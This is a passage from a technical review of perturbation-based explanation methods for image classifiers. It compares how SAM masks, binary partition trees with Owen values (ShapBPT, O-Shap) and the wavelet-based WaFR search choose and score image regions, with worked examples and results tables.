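Knab and colleagues showed 87 people the explanations from all five segmentations for 20 of the images. The participants ranked them from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). SAM's explanations averaged 4.16 and came top in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings. Felzenszwalb's had the next highest average, 3.25. According to the main text, all the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but according to the appendix, 28 of them were unpaid volunteers near the research group.

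The question was which picture best explained the predicted concept. The clear preference for object-shaped explanations is therefore evidence of plausibility, not of fidelity.

### Shapley values over SAM masks

*Explain Any Concept*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, also uses SAM's masks as segments but scores them with Shapley values, estimated from 50,000 random samples. Running the classifier on every sample would take more than 24 hours per image, so they train a small surrogate for each image. The surrogate takes a list of visible segments, predicts the values that would reach the classifier's last layer, and passes them through a copy of that layer. This requires the layer's weights, so the method isn't model-agnostic in the sense used here, although the paper describes it that way.

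For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method had an insertion area of 83.4%, compared with 76.6% for LIME on superpixels. The two methods differ in both their segments and their scoring. In a separate experiment that changed only the surrogate, replacing it with a linear model lowered the insertion area from 81.8% to 78.1% on ImageNet, and from 87.1% to 74.9% on COCO, another photograph collection. So the reused layer, and not only SAM, contributed to the result.

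Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* describes a simpler successor called Any Segment Explanation. It measures how the output changes when a segment is shown alone on a blank image and when only that segment is removed from the full image, then adds the two changes. In the earlier dog example, this gives 1.04 for the head, 0.64 for the body and 0.24 for the grass. Halving these scores gives 0.52, 0.32 and 0.12, close to the Shapley values of 0.48, 0.28 and 0.08. The method omits every intermediate combination of segments, which could matter when evidence depends on several of them, but it needs only two forward passes per segment and no access to the network's weights.

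On 10,000 images, Hasić found that the newer method took 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 60 for Explain Any Concept. With ResNet-50, its insertion area was 91.1% and its deletion area 9.0%, compared with 83.4% and 23.8%. Some of this improvement may come from the segments, because the newer method also uses masks from SAM 2 and adds a segment for any area the masks leave out.

### Selecting a small set of regions

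LIMA, from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, divides the image in advance and then searches for a small set of regions that supports the prediction. It can use SAM's masks or SLICO, a variant of SLIC, normally with 49 regions. It rates a set $S$ by

$$F(S) = 20\,s_{\text{cons}} + 5\,s_{\text{colla}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{conf}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{eff}}.$$

The consistency score $s_{\text{cons}}$ is high if the regions in $S$ are enough to make the network's internal representation of the image match the target class. The collaboration score $s_{\text{colla}}$ is high if hiding them destroys that match. The other two terms favour confident predictions and regions that differ from one another, but they have much less influence.

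LIMA starts with an empty set, tries adding each remaining region and keeps the one that gives the highest $F$. It also uses these trials to find weak candidates for the bottom of the ranking, so it fills the list from both ends. For 49 regions, this takes at most 1,660 forward passes instead of 2,500. The shortcut did worse than the full search on ImageBind, a large network that handles images, text and sound, with an insertion area of 0.746 compared with 0.810.

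For an ordinary classifier, LIMA needs the values entering the last layer and that layer's weights, although Chen and colleagues call it a black-box method because it doesn't use gradients. It needs less internal access for networks such as CLIP, which output a representation of the image.

### Whether classifiers use the regions people recognise

A two-step method that uses object-shaped segments assumes that the classifier's evidence has roughly the same boundaries as the objects. LIME did best with SAM masks on the hand-built network in *AttributionLab*, but that network met this condition by design because its evidence lay in visible coloured patches. LIMA's experiments are a harder test because they used the same search and objective with both kinds of region.

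| Classifier or dataset | Insertion, SLICO | Insertion, SAM | Deletion, SLICO | Deletion, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.744 | 0.715 | 0.093 | 0.191 |
| ImageBind | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.128 | 0.221 |
| LanguageBind | 0.606 | 0.669 | 0.064 | 0.223 |
| Bird species | 0.775 | 0.711 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

The first three rows each cover 5,000 correctly classified images, and the last covers 600. SAM had the worse deletion area in all four rows and the worse insertion area in three. But the number of SAM masks varied between images, so the comparison doesn't separate boundary quality from segment size. Chen and colleagues attribute SAM's results to masks that are too large and contain both helpful and harmful evidence. The evaluation also replaced hidden pixels with black. Blacking out an object accurately leaves its silhouette, which a classifier may still recognise.

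SAM did better on one test with misclassified images, which aimed to recover the correct class by showing at most a quarter of the picture. For CLIP, the highest confidence averaged 0.644 with SAM and 0.568 with SLICO. Precise object masks can therefore help isolate evidence for a label, even when they do worse over the full insertion curve.

In six examples, the better choice between SLICO and SAM depended on the image. For a ruddy turnstone, an Australian kelpie and a marmot, LIMA's selected regions covered an average of 21.6% of the image with SLICO and 66.5% with SAM. For a toaster, a green mamba and a mobile phone, they covered an average of 61.3% with SLICO and 18.1% with SAM. Chen and colleagues chose these images to illustrate both kinds of failure, so the examples don't show how common each kind is.

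The main objection to relying on recognisable objects is that the decisive evidence may be something else:

- **A texture.** EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra". DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal at depth one and areas with zebra-like markings at depth two. The second explanation is more informative, but hiding a striped area also removes part of the animal's shape. Testing the stripes themselves would require changing them while leaving the shape alone.
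- **A watermark.** SAM may not give a faint watermark its own mask, and DSEG-LIME discards any mask smaller than 500 pixels, roughly a 22-pixel square. The watermark then becomes part of a larger segment, and its effect is diluted.
- **The background.** SAM can outline background regions, and for one photograph that CLIP classified as "land mammal", DSEG-LIME highlighted both a deer and a mountain. But for the wolf classifier that relied on snow, even a perfect mask of the snow could score close to zero, because DSEG-LIME uses the mean-colour baseline.

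Knab and colleagues accept that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works, so they test interpretability with the user study and fidelity with the hiding tests. They also point out that the surrogate receives only SAM's segments, with no information from SAM about what they contain, so LIME can still give a recognisable object a low score.

This answers the objection that DSEG-LIME simply highlights whatever people recognise, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are right for the classifier. If a network uses only a dog's face, hiding the whole dog will still change the prediction, so the explanation will pass the test while overstating how much of the dog matters. Hiding the same small patches for every segmentation, as suggested earlier, would test this more directly.

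LIMEcraft lets the user draw segments by hand, which LIME then scores, so a suspicious mark that SAM would miss can still have its own segment. This works well for checking a specific suspicion, but the user has to know where to look.

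## ShapBPT: splitting a tree of image regions by Shapley value

Object masks from SAM and hand-drawn regions can both improve LIME's segments, but LIME can't revise those segments if they miss the evidence. ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, starts with many candidate segments instead of one fixed set. Before running the classifier, it arranges the pixels into a tree of regions, with the whole image at the top and single pixels at the bottom. It then uses adaptive refinement, working down from the top and splitting the regions that change the output most.

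### Building the tree from single pixels

The tree is called a binary partition tree (BPT). Each pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance between them, and repeats this until one region covers the image. The distance is

$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2(T_i, T_j)\cdot \text{area}(T_i, T_j)\cdot\sqrt{\text{pr}(T_i, T_j)}.$$

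All three terms describe the region that the merge would create. The term $\text{clr}^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel. The other two are the number of pixels and the perimeter. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,175 merges, and its tree contains 100,351 regions, including the single pixels.

The colour term favours evenly coloured regions, while the area term keeps the tree from becoming too lopsided. Suppose one merge would create a 40 by 50 pixel patch of sky with a colour range of 5 in each channel, and another would join a dog's black nose to some brown fur in a 5 by 8 pixel patch with a range of 100 in each channel. The distances are about 2 million and 6 million, so the sky merges first. If the patch of sky were 100 by 100 pixels, its distance would be 15 million and the nose would merge first, despite its strong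 contrast with the fur.

Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 photographs, with 100 forward passes for each. Dropping the perimeter lowered AU-IoU by 2.7% and max-IoU by 3.8%, while dropping colour lowered them by 12.6% and 24.4%. They could not drop area because the trees became too unbalanced. Both measures compare explanations with object outlines, so the test shows only that colour helps the regions match objects.

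### Owen values

The Shapley value averages a segment's effect over every order in which the segments could appear. The Owen value averages only over the orders that keep each group together. If the head and body of the dog in the earlier example form a group, the grass can come before or after both but not between them, which leaves four of the six orders. The scores below use the same eight outputs as before.

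| Scoring rule | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Owen value, head and body grouped | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Owen value, body and grass grouped | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Each row adds up to 0.84, but the grass scores twice as much in one grouping as in the other. Grouping can have a larger effect. If a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three regions are visible, each region has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two are grouped, they get 1/2 each and the third gets 0, because it is only added when neither or both of the others are visible, so it never changes the output. The tree therefore affects the scores even when ShapBPT splits it completely. Rashid and colleagues call their scores Shapley values for short, which hides this difference.

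In a binary tree, each region $T$ has two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. For a pixel $i$ in $T_1$, the recursive Owen formula is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

Here $Q$ is the context, the part of the image that is already visible. The formula averages two cases, one with the sibling $T_2$ visible and one with it hidden. If $T$ is not split further, its pixels share its effect equally:

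$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \frac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|},$$

where $v$ is the classifier's output with only the given regions visible. The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $T$ as the whole image. Wherever it stops, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty images.

### Four regions, two of which matter

As an example, an image has four regions of equal size, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The tree first divides it into $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, and the classifier outputs 1 only if $a$ and $c$ are both visible. The full image gives 1 and the empty one gives 0, so before any split each region scores 1/4.

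The first split requires two forward passes, one showing only $\{a,b\}$ and one showing only $\{c,d\}$, and both give 0. Each half now has a score in two contexts.

| Region | Already visible | Change in output | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | $\{c,d\}$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\{c,d\}$ | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $\{c,d\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | 1 | 1/2 |

Each half scores 1/2. If ShapBPT stops here, $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each, although $b$ does nothing. Splitting further can correct this dilution.

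To split $\{a,b\}$ while $\{c,d\}$ is visible, ShapBPT shows $\{a,c,d\}$, which gives 1, and $\{b,c,d\}$, which gives 0. Adding $a$ raises the output by 1 whether or not $b$ is there, and adding $b$ never changes it, so $a$ gets the whole 1/2. Splitting $\{c,d\}$ while $\{a,b\}$ is visible gives $c$ the other 1/2 in the same way, and the resulting attributions equal the Shapley values.

Splitting every region in every context would take ten passes, besides those for the full and empty images. Here the two rows with zero change don't need splitting, so six passes are enough. ShapBPT never shows only $a$ and $c$, because that combination would break up both groups.

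### Choosing what to split

In the paper, the method repeatedly splits the region with the largest total score until the budget of forward passes runs out. Each split takes two passes. According to ShapBPT's *Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt*, the software instead ranks each combination of region and context separately, by the absolute change in output times its weight, so it can split a region in one context but not in another.

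This is a better rule than the one in the paper. A region that strongly lowers the output would never have the largest total score, but it can have the largest absolute change. A region that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another also stays near the front of the queue. However, opposite effects inside a region can still cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, −3, 1 and 1, the first two pixels cancel, and a small budget would run out before ShapBPT separated them.

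ShapBPT handles redundant evidence better because it also measures each region with its sibling hidden. Suppose two regions lie in different halves of the image and either one alone can raise the output from 0 to 0.8. Each half then raises the output by 0.8 when it appears alone, so ShapBPT continues to split both.

The software chooses splits in fewer rounds than the rule suggests. By default, ShapBPT sends up to 64 masked images to the classifier together, so it chooses up to 32 splits before it gets any of their results. With a budget of 100 passes, it first splits everything down to eight regions, which takes 42 passes. It then uses the scores once, to choose which 29 of the 64 combinations of region and context to split. The resulting explanation can distinguish at most 16 regions. With a budget of 1,000, it chooses splits in 15 rounds after the first 42 passes. A smaller batch would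 make the method more adaptive, but probably slower on a graphics card.

If the software explains several classes in one run, it ranks each split by the class that changes most. The explanations then share the same regions, which keeps one advantage of fixed segments.

### Why depth is expensive

At depth $d$, a balanced tree has $2^d$ regions, and each region has $2^d$ possible contexts. The number of combinations is therefore $4^d$. If $a(d)$ is the number of passes needed to expand the whole tree to depth $d$, then

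$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0) = 0,$$

which gives 2, 10, 42, 170 and 682 for the first five levels, or $\tfrac23(4^d - 1)$ in general. Rashid and colleagues print $d-1$ in the exponent, which is off by one but doesn't affect their conclusion that the cost is $O(4^d)$. The cost is exponential in depth, but only quadratic in the number of regions. Twice as many regions require about four times as many passes. Reaching 256 regions takes 43,690 passes.

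Adaptive splitting avoids most of these passes when the evidence is in one place. Following a single branch down to depth $d$, in all of its contexts, takes $2(2^d - 1)$ passes. At depth eight this is 510 passes instead of 43,690. The number still roughly doubles with every level, and following a branch down to one pixel at depth 16 would take 131,070 passes.

ShapBPT can save more by leaving some contexts unsplit, but those contexts then contribute coarser scores. This didn't affect the result in the four-region example because the unsplit contexts had no effect on the output. If one of them had raised the output by 0.2, $a$ and $b$ would have received equal parts of that amount, regardless of which region caused the increase. The final map can therefore combine fine scores from some contexts with coarse scores from others.

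Rashid and colleagues require that a tree isolate the evidence after only a few cuts and that its segments be adjustable, because nobody knows in advance which regions matter. They argue that a grid tree fails the first requirement and that most fixed segmentations fail the second.

### SHAP's Partition Explainer

ShapBPT's splitting procedure is not new. The SHAP package already includes a Partition Explainer, described there as computing nested Owen values over a tree. For images, the usual tree halves each rectangle along its longer side, regardless of content. Danese and colleagues, who test ShapBPT and the Partition Explainer on large images, also describe both as Owen values over binary partitions.

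According to an older version of SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the method often leaves credit on a group instead of dividing it among the members, which is acceptable for images, where a group is a continuous area, but less so for tabular data. With an unlimited budget, the Partition Explainer gives the exact answer for its tree.

Comparing the two methods is therefore a fairly direct test of colour regions against rectangles, because they calculate scores in the same way and can use the same classifier, baseline and number of passes. The comparison does not test whether adaptive splitting helps, since both methods split adaptively.

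### Results at 100, 500 and 1,000 passes

Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes. They rescaled each image's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before measuring insertion and deletion areas, and also measured the two IoU scores. They plot the scores instead of tabulating them, so the table summarises their written comparison of the two trees.

| Images | Model | Number | ShapBPT compared with the Partition Explainer |
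|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ResNet-50 | 574 | Better deletion, slightly worse insertion |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | Ideal linear model | 574 | Better on all four scores at every budget |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | Swin transformer | 621 | Better on all four scores |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ViT-Base16 | 593 | Significantly better scores |
| COCO scenes | YOLO11s object detector | 274 | Better on most scores |
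| CelebA faces | Small convolutional network | 400 | More precise localisation |
| Hazelnuts, some with defects | Anomaly detector | 280 | Significantly better, especially max-IoU |

Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT with 100 passes beat most of the other methods, including several that use the network's gradients. If the experiments used the software's default batch size, these explanations distinguished at most 16 regions, and the scores influenced only the last round of splits. Most of the advantage over rectangles with 100 passes would then come from the colour tree, and little from choosing splits adaptively. One could measure the value of adaptive splitting by cutting the same colour tree at a fixed level and scoring those regions with the same number of passes, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

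The ideal linear model outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased because the correct explanation is known. In a separate test with budgets of up to 2,000 passes, the Partition Explainer needed a much larger budget to match ShapBPT on this model. This is good evidence that using colour regions helps locate the outlines of objects quickly. But the model is designed so that its evidence ends exactly at the object's edge, which needn't be true of a real classifier.

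The test was harder for LIME than it needed to be, because its number of Quickshift segments rose with the budget, from 20 to 200. By the earlier estimate of sampling noise, the average score would be about 2.5 times the random error at the lowest budget but smaller than the error at the highest. Some of the "LIME noise" that the paper describes therefore probably comes from this choice. Keeping 50 segments at the highest budget would have been fairer. For the hazelnuts, the appendix gives LIME's number of segments at 500 passes as 500 in one place and 100 in another. With 500 segments, the regression could fit its samples exactly.

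The paper's significance tests don't settle either comparison. They reject the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average score, but one very poor method could be enough to produce that result. A paired comparison of ShapBPT with each competitor on the same images would be more informative.

### Twenty people, four images

In the user study, 20 graduate students with some machine learning training ranked four explanations for each of four images (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench). Three of the explanations came from model-agnostic methods that each used 1,000 passes, and the fourth came from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients.

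| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not. LIME also had 200 segments here, the noisiest setting in the experiments. Participants were asked which map was most helpful for understanding the prediction, and said afterwards that they liked ShapBPT's clear, crisp maps. The study therefore measures plausibility, and Rashid and colleagues describe it as small and preliminary.

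### Colour decides which cuts are available

ShapBPT uses its scores to choose where to cut, but colour and shape determine the available cuts before the classifier runs. As with superpixels, the tree is the same for every label. If the tree joins part of the guitar in the dog-and-guitar photograph to similarly coloured fur, ShapBPT can't change that region's boundary. It can only go further down the tree until the two separate, and each extra level doubles the computation needed to follow that branch.

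In the four-region example, the number of passes needed for an exact explanation depends on the tree. If the first cut had divided the image into $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$, the first two passes would have given $\{a,c\}$ a score of 1 and $\{b,d\}$ a score of 0. That explanation is exact, while the original tree needed six passes. But ShapBPT only merges regions that touch, so if $a$ and $c$ were a dog's two eyes, they could not form a region without the fur between them.

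In principle, ShapBPT can reach any boundary, because the tree goes down to single pixels, but with a realistic budget it reaches only a small part of the tree. It meets the requirement for adjustable segments only in a limited sense, since it can change how deep it cuts but not the tree itself.

The limit comes from how ShapBPT builds its tree. The Owen formula would work with a different tree, and the software accepts one supplied by the user. Rashid and colleagues would like to use SAM's masks, but these overlap and don't form a nested hierarchy. One possible fix is to paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest and then merge neighbouring regions into a tree. They leave this for future work, and it would still build the tree without using the classifier.

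### O-Shap: using the classifier to build the tree

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the classifier's output when building the tree. Their method first finds edges in the image and treats each enclosed area as a segment. It then shows the classifier one segment at a time, with a mean value everywhere else. For neighbouring segments $G_i$ and $G_j$, it calculates

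$$w(e_{ij}) = |f(G_i) - f(G_j)|$$

and merges those with similar outputs. It repeats this at each level until one region covers the image, and then computes Owen values over the result. The edges still determine which boundaries exist, but the classifier helps to decide which ones disappear first.

The aim is to satisfy the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property, which requires that if the model recognises a class in one region, it also recognises that class in every larger region of the tree that contains it. For example, if the model labels a region "dog" because it contains a dog's face, it should also label every larger region around it "dog". Zhou and colleagues point out that a grid can't guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add so much background that the model no longer recognises the class.

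They offer a proof that their merging rule does guarantee it, but the proof assumes that a merged region's output is about the average of its parts' outputs. Not all classifiers behave like this. For example, a network that recognises pictures of exactly one coin would accept each of two coins separately but reject them together. The whole image is at the top of every tree, so no tree that separates the two coins can satisfy the condition for that image. The Owen formula doesn't need the condition, and its scores add up correctly for any tree.

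The merging rule also misses evidence that works only in combination. In the four-region example, each region produces an output of 0 when shown alone, so all the differences are 0 and the classifier's outputs provide no basis for merging $a$ with $c$ rather than with $b$. The rule works better for a classifier that adds up contributions, but it compares the total output of each segment instead of the output per pixel. A small segment with strong evidence can therefore merge with a large segment with weak evidence.

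The classifier influences the regions, but Zhou and colleagues choose merges to minimise differences between neighbouring segments rather than the error of the final explanation, so their method isn't joint learning as defined earlier. Their merging objective, as printed, is smallest when nothing merges, so a separate threshold has to determine how much merging happens.

The segmentation ablation compares O-Shap with SHAP on a grid tree, SHAP on SLIC segments and SHAP without segmentation. It shows heat maps for six images but reports no scores. O-Shap's maps follow the objects more closely than the others.

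A separate table does give scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, but it omits the grid and SLIC versions.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Bounding-box score | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

O-Shap clearly leads on mean IoU, is almost level with SHAP on the pointing game and is the worst of these three on bounding boxes. All three scores measure localisation. Zhou and colleagues also list the area over the perturbation curve among their metrics, but the table doesn't include it. O-Shap's advantage in matching object outlines is therefore better supported than any advantage in fidelity, and neither result isolates the effect of using the classifier to build the tree. Isolating that effect would require running O-Shap and ShapBPT's colour tree with the same Owen calculation and the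 same total number of passes, including those O-Shap uses for merging.

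## WaFR: refining regions where the classifier responds

O-Shap lets the classifier influence which regions merge, but edges in the image still limit where a boundary can lie. Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), from Danese and colleagues, is an adaptive refinement method that divides the image without using edges or colour. It hides large squares one at a time, splits those with the largest effect on the output into equal quarters, and repeats this with the smaller squares. The possible cuts are therefore fixed in advance, but the classifier's responses determine which ones WaFR makes.

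### The search

The search runs only on images larger than the classifier's usual input, which is 224 pixels wide in most of the experiments. WaFR starts with a 4 by 4 grid of 16 squares. It hides each square $Q$ separately and records the effect

$$\Delta(Q) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus Q}),$$

where $f$ is the class's score before conversion to a probability. It then quarters every square whose effect, in either direction, is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level. If the largest effect is 2.0, for example, it quarters every square with an effect above 0.5 or below −0.5. WaFR treats the new squares in the same way, and stops when they are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget of 2,048 forward passes runs out.

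Because the threshold is relative, the square with the largest effect always qualifies, however small that effect is. The search would still end in a few tiny squares on an image with no localised evidence, so a tiny highlighted square is weak evidence that the classifier relies on a region that small.

The number of passes is easy to work out. The intact image takes one pass and the first grid takes 16. Each division creates four squares, which take one pass each. If WaFR divides at most $k$ squares per level and there are $\ell$ levels of division, the search takes at most

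$$1 + 16 + 4k\ell = 17 + 4k\ell$$

passes. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide, and halving that width eight times gives 8 pixels, so $\ell = 8$. Dividing one square per level then takes at most $17 + 4 \cdot 8 = 49$ passes. Hiding every 8-pixel square in turn would take $1{,}024^2 + 1 = 1{,}048{,}577$.

The saving depends on the evidence being compact. In synthetic scenes with one checkerboard target, WaFR needed 4.7 more passes each time the image's width doubled, close to the 4 that the formula gives for $k = 1$. The evidence in real tumours is less compact. On 8,192-pixel crops from tissue slides, the average number of squares that WaFR divided rose from 3.3 at the first level to 27.4 at the finest, and an explanation took 559 passes on average.

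WaFR's baseline is a heavily pixelated copy of the image, with 16 by 16 cells, each filled with its mean colour. WaFR uses the same copy for every square, so dividing a square doesn't change what replaces its pixels. This avoids the problem with LIME's mean-colour baseline, where moving a boundary also changes the replacement. But the copy keeps the broad layout of colours, so hiding a clear blue sky still barely changes the image.

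Using the pixelated baseline instead of plain grey reduced the average search on one set of industrial photographs from 143 passes to 98 and improved localisation. Grey did better on deletion with logarithmic steps, but that test also used grey. The pixelated baseline did better with ROAD, which fills in missing pixels from their neighbours.

### Small spots and broad regions

The search doesn't rank the areas it leaves undivided, so WaFR ranks them with a regression on 127 random masks. Each mask hides about half the patches in a 16 by 16 grid. On images at the classifier's usual size, WaFR uses only this regression, with 1,023 masks.

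With 256 patches and 127 masks, ordinary least squares would have more unknowns than equations, so WaFR uses the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. WaFR gives the lasso two ways to describe the same effects. A patch term changes the score of one patch. A Haar wavelet raises the scores in one half of a larger square and lowers them in the other, or does this with alternating quarters. Together with a constant term, a few wavelets can describe a large block of patches with equal scores.

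The regression favors the description with the smaller penalty. Patch terms are penalized half as much as wavelets. If one patch has an effect of 1 and the rest have none, the penalty is 0.5 with a patch term and about 2.9 with wavelets. For an 8 by 8 block in which every patch has an effect of 1, the penalty is 32 with patch terms and 16 with wavelets, provided that the block lines up with the wavelets' squares. For a 4 by 4 block, the penalties are nearly equal, at 8 with patch terms and 10 with wavelets. Small spots therefore usually come from patch terms and broad regions from wavelets.

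This step is closer to joint learning than the search is, because the lasso selects the patterns and sets their scores together by minimising one objective. But it can only select from patterns fixed in advance, and it can't place a boundary inside a patch.

Danese and colleagues also ran a good control for the wavelets. They scrambled the positions of the patches inside the wavelets, which kept the number of terms the same but broke the link between wavelets and neighbouring patches. The results below are for ResNet-50 with 127 masks, and $R^2$ is measured on masks not used in the fit.

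| Regression | $R^2$ on new masks | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Patch terms only | 0.580 | 0.667 |
| With scrambled wavelets | 0.604 | 0.683 |
| With normal wavelets | 0.612 | 0.690 |

About three quarters of the gain in $R^2$ remained after scrambling. So most of the benefit seems to come from having a second way to spread effects over many patches, and only a small part from describing connected regions. The constant term, which scrambling doesn't affect, may explain some of the remaining gain.

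WaFR adds a small correction for patches that the lasso has set to the same value, often zero. It then combines the two maps. Small squares from the search that have a positive effect rank first, and everything else ranks below them in the order given by the regression.

### Ordinary photographs

At 224 pixels there is no search, so WaFR scores fixed patches 14 pixels wide. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs.

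| Method | Forward passes | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 |
| Partition Explainer | 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 |
| h-Shap | 64 | 0.332 | 0.513 | 0.118 |
| LIMA | 1,766 | 0.141 | 0.675 | 0.256 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 |
| WaFR | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 |

The Partition Explainer beat WaFR on deletion and insertion but used about five times as many passes. WaFR had the best μFidelity, but its regression has an advantage on this measure because it estimates the effect of removing random sets of square patches, and μFidelity tests almost the same thing. Danese and colleagues also tuned two of WaFR's settings on ResNet-50, using other photographs from the same collection. On DeiT-B/16, a transformer, ShapBPT had the lower deletion area (0.209 against 0.237).

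To test when the search helps, they also ran it on small images and left it out on larger ones. The regression-only version always used 1,024 passes.

| Images | Measure | With search | Regression only | Passes with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 224 pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.040 | 306 |
| Four photographs in a grid, 448 pixels | Share of positive score on the right photograph | 0.889 | 0.802 | 373 |
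| Industrial defects, 512 pixels | Share of positive score in the defect's box | 0.664 | 0.408 | 198 |
| Industrial defects, 512 pixels | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.903 | 198 |

AUROC is the probability that a pixel inside the marked defect ranks above a pixel just outside it, so 0.5 is chance level. These are some of the most direct comparisons of adaptive refinement with fixed regions, although the numbers of passes differ. The search made the explanation worse on ordinary photographs and better on larger images, but the grid test suits it unusually well because WaFR cuts exactly along the borders between the four photographs.

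### Industrial images and whole slides

The next table covers 100 defective items from the VisA collection, 92 from Real-IAD, and 45 scans of lymph nodes with tumours. "Energy" is the share of positive score inside the defect's bounding box. The third column shows this share after all but the top 0.1% of pixels are set to zero.

| Method | VisA AUROC | VisA energy | VisA energy, top 0.1% | Real-IAD AUROC | Real-IAD energy | Slide AUROC |
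|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.656 | 0.056 | 0.413 | 0.700 | 0.093 | 0.744 |
| Partition Explainer | 0.825 | 0.377 | 0.514 | 0.874 | 0.745 | 0.736 |
| h-Shap | 0.652 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.664 | 0.357 | 0.922 |
| LIMA | 0.796 | 0.039 | 0.205 | 0.739 | 0.036 | 0.725 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.585 | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.608 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.949 |

WaFR leads on the energy score partly because of where each method puts zero. RISE gives positive scores to nearly the whole image, whereas WaFR gives them only to squares that its search has resolved. RISE's energy score is therefore almost zero until one removes the low-ranked pixels, which raises it from 0.021 to 0.585 on VisA, not far below WaFR's 0.658. When Danese and colleagues also kept the regression's positive scores, WaFR's energy score fell to 0.620 on VisA and 0.865 on Real-IAD, still the best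 result on both.

RISE and WaFR had the same AUROC on both industrial datasets, although RISE used 4,096 passes. On the crops from tissue slides, WaFR's AUROC was 0.684, below ShapBPT (0.739) and Sobol (0.752), which estimates how much of the output's variation each region causes. The Partition Explainer had slightly higher energy than WaFR on these crops, but the difference was not significant.

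The whole slides are up to 110,848 pixels wide. The classifier processes them in patches 224 pixels wide, so the search stops at single patches and AUROC is computed over patches instead of pixels. WaFR took a median of 176 passes per slide in a sample of 20 slides with and without tumours.

WaFR's lead over h-Shap is less certain than it looks from the averages. On the 31 of 45 slides that h-Shap finished within its limit of 40,000 passes, WaFR's average lead was 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.049. In a second comparison, where every method hid only whole patches, the lead was significant at the 5% level. LIME's AUROC rose from 0.744 in the table to 0.818 in that comparison, so its lower score was partly due to masks that cut through patches. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, scored higher than all of these methods, at 0.993.

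The search contributes little to the high AUROC. Removing it on ten tumour slides lowered AUROC by only 0.009, because the regression had already found the approximate area of the tumour. But the search helped find the right patch within that area. Without it, the highest-ranked patch lay in a tumour on six slides instead of all ten.

WaFR's speed depends partly on reusing stored patch features. Without this reuse, WaFR took a median of 16 minutes per slide, while LIME with 1,000 passes took 1.1 hours and h-Shap took 19 hours.

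### Two copies, either one sufficient

Redundant evidence can make WaFR's search skip an area that matters. Suppose an image contains two copies of an object, A and B, in different starting squares, and the classifier outputs the higher of their scores, or 0 if neither is visible.

| Hidden | Output if both copies score 5.0 | Output if A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
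| A | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

When the two copies are equal, hiding either one doesn't change the output. All 16 effects are zero, and the search stops after 17 passes without finding anything, so the final map comes from the regression. This map shows both copies, because the regression's random masks sometimes hide them together. With B hidden in half the masks, showing A raises the average output from 2.5 to 5.0, and the same is true of B.

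The result is worse when the copies are slightly unequal. Hiding A now lowers the output by 0.2, the largest effect in the image, so WaFR narrows that region to a few small squares. Hiding B still changes nothing, so B stays inside a large undivided square. The final map gives a positive score only to A, although B could support almost the same output by itself. B should still rank high among the remaining areas, but a user who looks only at positive areas would miss it.

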